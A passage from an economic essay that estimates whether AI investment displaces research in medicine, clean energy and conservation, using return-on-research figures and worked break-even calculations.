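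In a companion project to make new compounds, researchers at Berkeley reported that their robotic laboratory had produced 41 of 58 targets in 17 days, but other chemists who reanalysed the data concluded in 2024 that it had made no new materials. Even at the claimed pace of about three and a half attempts a day, one such laboratory would need some 300 years to try all 381,000 crystals. As in drug discovery, making and testing the candidates takes far longer than generating them. The crystal list may prove valuable, but it has not yet sped up or delayed progress in clean energy.

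### Small systems and large data centres

Nearly all of these gains came from small, specialised systems. GraphCast has about 37 million adjustable numbers, compared with 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Training GraphCast took about four weeks on 32 chips, while one large data centre can hold 100,000. The British solar forecasts used a method that runs on an ordinary computer. Like AlphaFold, these systems needed only a tiny part of today's computing power, so their benefits are poor evidence for building more large data centres.

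Governments could pay for many more systems like these. Public spending on energy research in IEA countries is about 0.05 per cent of GDP, half its level after the oil shocks of the 1970s, according to the IEA's *Energy innovation*. Energy start-ups now also have to compete with AI companies for investors.

Amodei argues that general-purpose AI could do nearly everything a medical researcher does, and his argument may apply to energy too. But an IEA survey of energy companies found that a lack of digital skills was the largest barrier to using AI. Only 10 per cent of the world's electricity consumption is in places with open electricity data, and more chips would not provide the missing data.

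Chatbots might help with the skills, since an engineer at a small utility can ask one to write forecasting software. This kind of help needs little power. The IEA calculates that answering every internet search with a simple AI text reply would take less than 4 TWh a year, under 1 per cent of what data centres use now. AI agents that work through long tasks can use hundreds or thousands of times more electricity per request, and the IEA's forecast of rapid growth depends largely on such uses. The environmental case for the largest data centres therefore depends on whether agents will produce clean technology that small models and human engineers could not.

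### Conservation

Conservation competes with data centres much less than clean energy does. A national park mainly needs money, legal protection for its land, and people to enforce that protection, not transformers or gas turbines.

The usual estimate of the funding gap comes from a 2020 study by the Paulson Institute, The Nature Conservancy and Cornell University. It found that the world spent $124–143 billion a year on protecting biodiversity and needed to spend $722–967 billion a year by 2030. The gap of about $700 billion a year is somewhat less than five technology companies planned to invest in 2026. In the 2022 global biodiversity agreement in Montreal, governments planned to close most of the gap by cutting harmful subsidies, such as those for destructive farming and fishing, by $500 billion a year. They hoped to raise the other $200 billion as new funding. AI companies don't control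 the subsidies, so stopping the AI boom would not reform them.

Protected areas also fall far short in size and staffing. Governments agreed in Montreal to protect 30 per cent of land and sea by 2030, but by 2024 they had protected about 17.6 per cent of land and 8.4 per cent of the ocean. In a 2022 study in *Nature Sustainability*, Appleton and colleagues estimated that protected areas had about 286,000 rangers and would need 1.5 million to look after 30 per cent of the world's land.

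AI has made wildlife and fishing much easier to monitor. Ecologists once relied on volunteers to sort photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. In 2018 Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained a neural network on 3.2 million of these photographs and found that it could label 99.3 per cent of them as accurately as the volunteers did. This would save more than 17,000 hours of work on a collection of that size. Researchers led by the non-profit Global Fishing Watch used AI to search satellite images for ships and reported in 2024 that about three-quarters of industrial fishing vessels did not show up in public tracking systems.

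Detecting environmental damage does not stop it unless someone acts on the information. In a randomised trial in the Peruvian Amazon, researchers gave 39 indigenous communities satellite alerts about deforestation, and trained and paid local people to patrol. Compared with communities without the programme, forest loss was 52 per cent lower in the first year and 21 per cent lower in the second. The trial can't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the paid patrols. A 2021 study of 22 tropical countries by Moffette and colleagues found that alerts anyone could subscribe to reduced the probability of deforestation by about 18 per cent in Africa and had no detectable effect elsewhere.

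Brazil's experience suggests that enforcement matters more than better detection. Brazil has had fast satellite alerts for the Amazon since 2004, relying largely on human analysts. The alerts continued when President Jair Bolsonaro's government weakened environmental enforcement, but deforestation rose to about 13,000 square kilometres in 2021. After a new government sent inspectors back, deforestation fell to about 5,800 square kilometres in 2025. AI could help inspectors choose where to go, but it can't replace them.

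No large conservation funder is known to have cut land or wildlife programmes to pay for AI. The Bezos Earth Fund, which Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos created with a pledge of $10 billion, has made the clearest move towards AI. In 2024 it offered up to $100 million for projects that use AI for the climate and nature, and in October 2025 it gave 15 teams a total of $30 million. The full offer is 1 per cent of the pledge, and much of it pays for conservation work, such as identifying species. The dismantling of the US aid agency in 2025 did far more damage to conservation, since the agency had been spending several hundred million dollars a year on biodiversity.

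## Estimating the net effect

It is hard to weigh a cancelled biology grant against a drug that arrives a year early unless both are in the same unit. Two short formulas put them in dollars. One gives the harm that a year of AI spending does to medicine by displacing research, and the other gives the good it does by speeding research up:

**Loss** = AI spending × displaced share × medical part × social return per dollar

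**Gain** = yearly value of new treatments × years brought forward × part due to the spending

The loss to medicine depends on how much of the displaced money would have gone to medical research. Suppose AI companies spend $100 billion, a fifth of which displaces other spending, and 5 per cent of the displaced money would have paid for medical research. Medicine then loses $1 billion of research. If each of those dollars would have produced $10 of benefits, the loss is $10 billion. Now suppose the AI spending also brings forward treatments worth $40 billion a year. They have to arrive three months early to make up for the loss, and any earlier is a net gain.

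The same steps work for clean energy or conservation, with that field's part and return in place of medicine's.

### How reliable each term is

AI spending is the easiest term to measure. For the United States, it is the roughly $440 billion a year spent above the old trend.

The displaced share is much less certain. Furman documented a fall in other private investment of 0.7 per cent of GDP, or about $235 billion a year, which puts a rough upper limit of a little over half on that share.

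National accounts give a reasonable starting figure for the medical part, because statisticians count research as investment. Drug makers invested $150.3 billion in research in 2024, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Private Fixed Investment in Intellectual Property Products*. The Bureau's *Gross Private Domestic Investment* puts all private investment at an annual rate of $5.7 trillion in the second quarter of 2026. Drug research is therefore about 2.6 per cent of the total, or 3 per cent after subtracting data centres and their equipment.

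Three per cent is probably a little low, because some medical research happens outside drug companies. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) cites 2008 figures showing that biotechnology and medical-device firms together spent about 60 per cent as much on research as drug companies did. Adding them in the same proportion raises the medical part to about 5 per cent. It could be higher if expensive loans hurt drug research most, though large drug companies depend little on lenders.

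Private research investment in the U.S. rose from $769 billion in 2023 to $844 billion in 2025, or about 10 per cent before inflation, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis. But this total includes technology companies' own research on AI, so medical research could have shrunk even as the total grew. Drug makers' research spending doubled between 2017 and 2023, then fell by half a per cent in 2024. AI spending only began to rise above its trend in the middle of 2024, so it is unlikely to be the main cause of that fall.

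The estimates for the terms in the gain formula are far weaker. No AI-discovered drug had full approval by November 2026, so nobody has measured how many years sooner AI delivers treatments, or what those treatments are worth. The share of the gain due to the spending is also a guess. None of the gain from small systems such as AlphaFold is due to the recent data centres, but much of the gain from future drugs may be if general-purpose models do most of the work on them.

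### What a dollar of research returns

Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, estimate the return on all American research with a thought experiment. Suppose the country stopped all research for one year and then resumed the same projects. It would save a year's research spending, about 2.7 per cent of GDP. But income per person, which normally grows by 1.8 per cent a year, would stay flat for that year and then resume growing at the same rate, leaving Americans 1.8 per cent poorer than otherwise in every later year.

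Jones and Summers discount future income by 5 per cent for each year of waiting, because it is worth less than income today. A permanent loss of 1.8 per cent is then worth 1.8 ÷ 0.05, or 36 per cent of one year's GDP. Research spending is 2.7 per cent of GDP, so each dollar of research yields 36 ÷ 2.7, or about $13.30, in benefits. In symbols, the return is (g ÷ r) ÷ (x ÷ y), where g is the growth rate, r is the discount rate and x ÷ y is research spending as a share of GDP.

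That calculation attributes all growth in income per person to research, which is generous. If the benefits take 20 years to arrive, the return falls to $4.90. If companies must build new machines and buildings before they can use new ideas, and that cost is included, it falls to between $4.00 and $5.30. Other corrections raise the return, because GDP leaves out most of the value of living longer and understates improvements in products. Jones and Summers give about $5 as a cautious estimate, and $10 to $20 after allowing for health or for errors in measuring inflation.

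These are average returns, but the marginal return matters more here. Jones and Summers put it between $3.70 and $11.40, depending on how much an extra researcher duplicates others' work. In their lowest case, doubling research effort would produce only 17 per cent more new ideas.

Azoulay and colleagues studied medicine with a method that comes closer to showing cause and effect. NIH ranks applications by reviewers' scores and funds them in order until the money runs out. Projects just above and just below the cut-off are about equally good, so a research area with an unusual number of projects just above it gets extra money by luck. The researchers used this extra money to compare 14,085 combinations of disease, scientific field and year. An extra $10 million from NIH led private companies to take out 2.7 more patents, more than half of them for diseases other than the one the grants were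 for.

Azoulay and colleagues linked patents to marketed drugs and estimated that each NIH dollar leads to about $2.34 of drug sales. They cite studies in which a medical innovation is worth 4 to 20 times as much to society as to the company that sells it, which would make the return $9 to $47. This range is too generous, because companies must pay for trials and factories out of their sales. Some economists also think certain costly treatments are worth far less to society than their sellers earn. Azoulay and colleagues declined to give a single rate of return, and the upper part of the range deserves little weight.

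Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, estimated the return on public research as a whole. They searched the legislative history of five federal agencies for budget changes unrelated to the state of the economy, then examined how productivity changed. Civilian research returned 140 to 210 per cent, and their longer study, *The Returns to Government R&D*, gives the same range for the whole postwar period. They found no clear return on defence research.

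Those are yearly rates, so they look much larger than they really are next to the other figures. Fieldhouse and Mertens assume that research loses 16 per cent of its value each year as newer work replaces it. With that assumption and a 5 per cent discount rate, a return of 140 to 210 per cent a year makes each dollar spent worth roughly $7 to $10 in total.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, last updated in September 2025, estimates that saving a life costs $3,500 with vitamin A supplements, $4,000 with seasonal malaria medicine, $4,500 with payments that encourage parents in northern Nigeria to vaccinate their children, and $5,500 with mosquito nets. At $10 million per life, the usual American figure, these programmes return about $1,800 to $2,900 in benefits per dollar spent.

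| Spending | Benefit per dollar | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All US research, average | $13.30, or about $5 on cautious assumptions | Jones and Summers |
| All US research, marginal | $3.70–11.40 | Jones and Summers |
| US public civilian research | $7–10 (converted from yearly rates) | Fieldhouse and Mertens |
| NIH grants | $2.34 in drug sales alone | Azoulay and colleagues |
| US public energy research | at least $3 | IEA |
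| Health programmes in poor countries | $1,800–2,900 (at $10 million per life) | GiveWell |

For medical research, $10 is a reasonable starting figure. It is near the top of the marginal range, but that range leaves out the value of longer lives, which is the main purpose of medicine.

### The American medical case

If AI displaces $235 billion of other investment in a year and 3 per cent of that would have gone to medical research, medical research loses about $7 billion. If each dollar of that research would have produced $10 in benefits to society, the loss to society is about $70 billion, or about 0.2 per cent of GDP.

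To find the break-even point, suppose AI brings forward treatments that prevent 1 per cent of American deaths. About three million Americans die each year, so the treatments would save 30,000 lives a year, worth $300 billion at $10 million per life. Suppose also that the AI spending accounts for half of the time saved, and smaller tools and ordinary research for the other half. Each year of acceleration is then worth $150 billion. Dividing the $70 billion loss by $150 billion gives 0.47 years, so the treatments would have to arrive 5.6 months earlier to break even.

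That figure is for one year of AI spending. If the boom displaced as much research every year for five years, the treatments would have to come 28 months sooner to make up for the loss. The calculation ignores discounting, which would shrink both sides by similar amounts because the benefits of the lost research and the new treatments would all reach patients years from now.

The answer changes enormously with the inputs:

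| | Optimistic | Starting case | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displaced investment | $60 billion | $235 billion | $235 billion |
| Medical part | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| Lost medical research | $1.8 billion | $7 billion | $23.5 billion |
| Social return per dollar | $5 | $10 | $20 |
| **Loss** | **$9 billion** | **$70 billion** | **$470 billion** |
| Yearly value of treatments | $300 billion | $300 billion | $75 billion |
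| Part due to the spending | all | half | a quarter |
| **Break-even acceleration** | **11 days** | **5.6 months** | **25 years** |

The optimistic column assumes that AI caused only a quarter of the fall in other investment. The pessimistic column doubles the broader 5 per cent estimate of the medical part, in case high interest rates hit medicine twice as hard as the rest of the economy. Private medical research would then have been about a tenth smaller than without AI. The $75 billion figure assumes that the treatments mostly help old people, who gain ten more years of life instead of about forty.

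The break-even time reaches 25 years only if several assumptions are pessimistic at once. In the starting case, raising only the medical share from 3 to 10 per cent lengthens it from 5.6 to 19 months. Lowering only the return to $20 lengthens it to 11 months, and valuing the treatments at $75 billion lengthens it to 22. The result is just as sensitive to optimistic assumptions. If the treatments prevented 10 per cent of deaths instead of 1 per cent, the break-even time would be 17 days.

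The starting case assumes the highest plausible displacement, which favours the critics, but it still offers optimists little comfort. The gain of 5.6 months, though it sounds small, applies to treatments that work and prevent 30,000 deaths a year, and AI has yet to produce one. If it never does, faster laboratory work won't recover the $70 billion.

A different version of the calculation doesn't require guessing the return. In the thought experiment by Jones and Summers, losing a whole year of research delays all later progress by a year. Losing a fraction of a year's research should therefore delay progress by roughly the same fraction of a year, if research is worth about as much at the margin as on average. Drug makers and NIH together spend about $200 billion a year on medical research, so losing $7 billion would delay medical progress by 3.5 per cent of a year, or 13 days. AI would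 make up for that if each year of spending on it moved medical research as a whole forward by 13 days.

The 13-day figure is much lower than 5.6 months because it applies to every future treatment, not only to one group of treatments that prevents 1 per cent of deaths. It is the right figure if AI speeds up biology in general, as Amodei expects, and 5.6 months is the right one if AI helps with only a few diseases.

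### Public budgets

When a government agency has a fixed budget, nearly every extra dollar it spends on AI displaces a dollar of other spending, and nearly all of that can be medical research. For example, each dollar that NIH moves from biology grants to AI computing displaces a full dollar of medical research. In the starting case for private spending, each extra dollar of AI investment displaces 53 cents of other investment, of which 3 per cent, or 1.6 cents, is medical research. Moving $1 billion within NIH therefore displaces as much medical research as about $60 billion of private AI spending.

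Suppose NIH moved 5 per cent of its $48.7 billion budget, or $2.4 billion, to AI. At a return of $10 per dollar, the grants it gave up would have been worth $24 billion. Estimates by Azoulay and colleagues suggest that each year of such a shift would lead to about 650 fewer private patents and one or two fewer drugs, since roughly $1.5 billion of NIH money leads to one extra drug. The drug estimate is shaky because the researchers could link only 332 drugs to NIH grants. Private companies would have to spend another $150 billion on AI to displace the same amount of research.

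Cuts to public research funding can also reduce private research by leaving companies with fewer discoveries to develop. Azoulay and colleagues found that NIH grants increased the total number of private patents in a field, so the grants did not just fund work that companies would have done anyway.

But the agency's new AI projects are research too, so the net loss is what the old grants would have returned minus what the AI projects return. If the AI projects return $8 per dollar, NIH's $2.4 billion shift costs society about $5 billion. If they return $12, society gains about $5 billion. An agency can choose AI projects for their medical value, whereas a chatbot company's data centre helps medicine only incidentally or through a general-purpose model that scientists later use.

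When a budget shrinks, the formula should count only the money that moved to AI. The White House asked Congress to cut about $5 billion from NIH for 2027, but most of that money was not going to AI, so its displaced share is close to zero. The budget cut itself would cause the loss, which at $10 per dollar would be $50 billion, not far below the starting estimate for the entire private boom. The National Science Foundation is a better example, because AI may have gained about $167 million there while older programmes shrank. At $7 to $10 per dollar, the research it replaced was worth roughly $1.2–1.7 billion, although much of that research was not medical.

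The same calculation applies to a foundation with a fixed budget, but the return it could lose is much higher. If Open Philanthropy had taken all of its $40 million for AI safety from its money for mosquito nets, about 7,300 fewer lives would have been saved, based on GiveWell's estimate of the cost per life saved. Nobody has shown that the AI safety money came from the money for nets.

### Clean energy

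For the climate, the loss formula needs a second term because data centres add to emissions directly. The first term is displaced research. If AI had caused the 50 large venture funds to halve their energy investment, start-ups would have lost $5–8 billion a year. At the IEA's minimum return of $3 per dollar, that investment would have been worth $15–24 billion a year. This estimate is rough because the IEA's figure is for public research, not start-ups.

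The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 2023 that each tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage. The lost energy innovation is therefore as harmful as emitting another 80–125 million tonnes a year. Data centres would emit more than that, with the IEA projecting about 350 million tonnes from their electricity in 2035. To break even in that year, AI would have to cut emissions elsewhere by 430–475 million tonnes, which is about 15 per cent of Stern and colleagues' low estimate of what AI could save. Some of the 350 million tonnes would come from data centres not used for AI.

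### What the formulas leave out

The worked cases add up dollars without regard to who receives them. A drug that only rich Americans can afford counts in full, because the $10 million per life reflects what Americans are willing to pay for safety. The return on research used in these cases also leaves out most of the benefit abroad. De Souza, Fieldhouse and colleagues calculate in *The Effects of U.S. Public R&D on Global Growth* that the worldwide return on American public civilian research is about twice the return within the United States. The foreign gains are concentrated in countries outside the OECD, most of them poorer. A cut to public research could therefore do as much harm abroad as at home.

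Catastrophic risk could outweigh everything else in the calculation. By Charles Jones's method, as Gilson describes it, an extra one-in-50,000 risk that AI kills all of the roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $68 billion, almost as much as the starting estimate of lost research. Nobody can measure a risk that small. A reader who believes a year of AI spending adds that much risk would roughly double the estimated loss, while one who believes it makes such disasters less likely would subtract the benefit.

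A crash could cut research of every kind. In Furman's simulation, which treats a bust as the boom in reverse, losing both data-centre investment and the gains in AI shares would lower growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second. Investors who had lost money on AI would have less to put into biotech, and the government would collect less tax. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that more than a quarter of the spending cuts in the three latest American deficit-reduction packages came from research budgets, though Congress mostly cut defence research and spared or increased civilian research. A crash would also end any crowding out, so some laboratories might find it easier to borrow.

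Finally, the loss from a displaced dollar ends in the formulas when the money returns. In the one-year pause that Jones and Summers imagine, scientists go back to the same projects, but real laboratories close and their staff find other work. If 100 young biologists leave for a year, biology loses 100 years of work, but if they never return and would have had 30-year careers, it loses 3,000. Jones and Summers think the United States could train or admit many more researchers, which would limit the damage, but new recruits would need most of a decade to replace the people who left.
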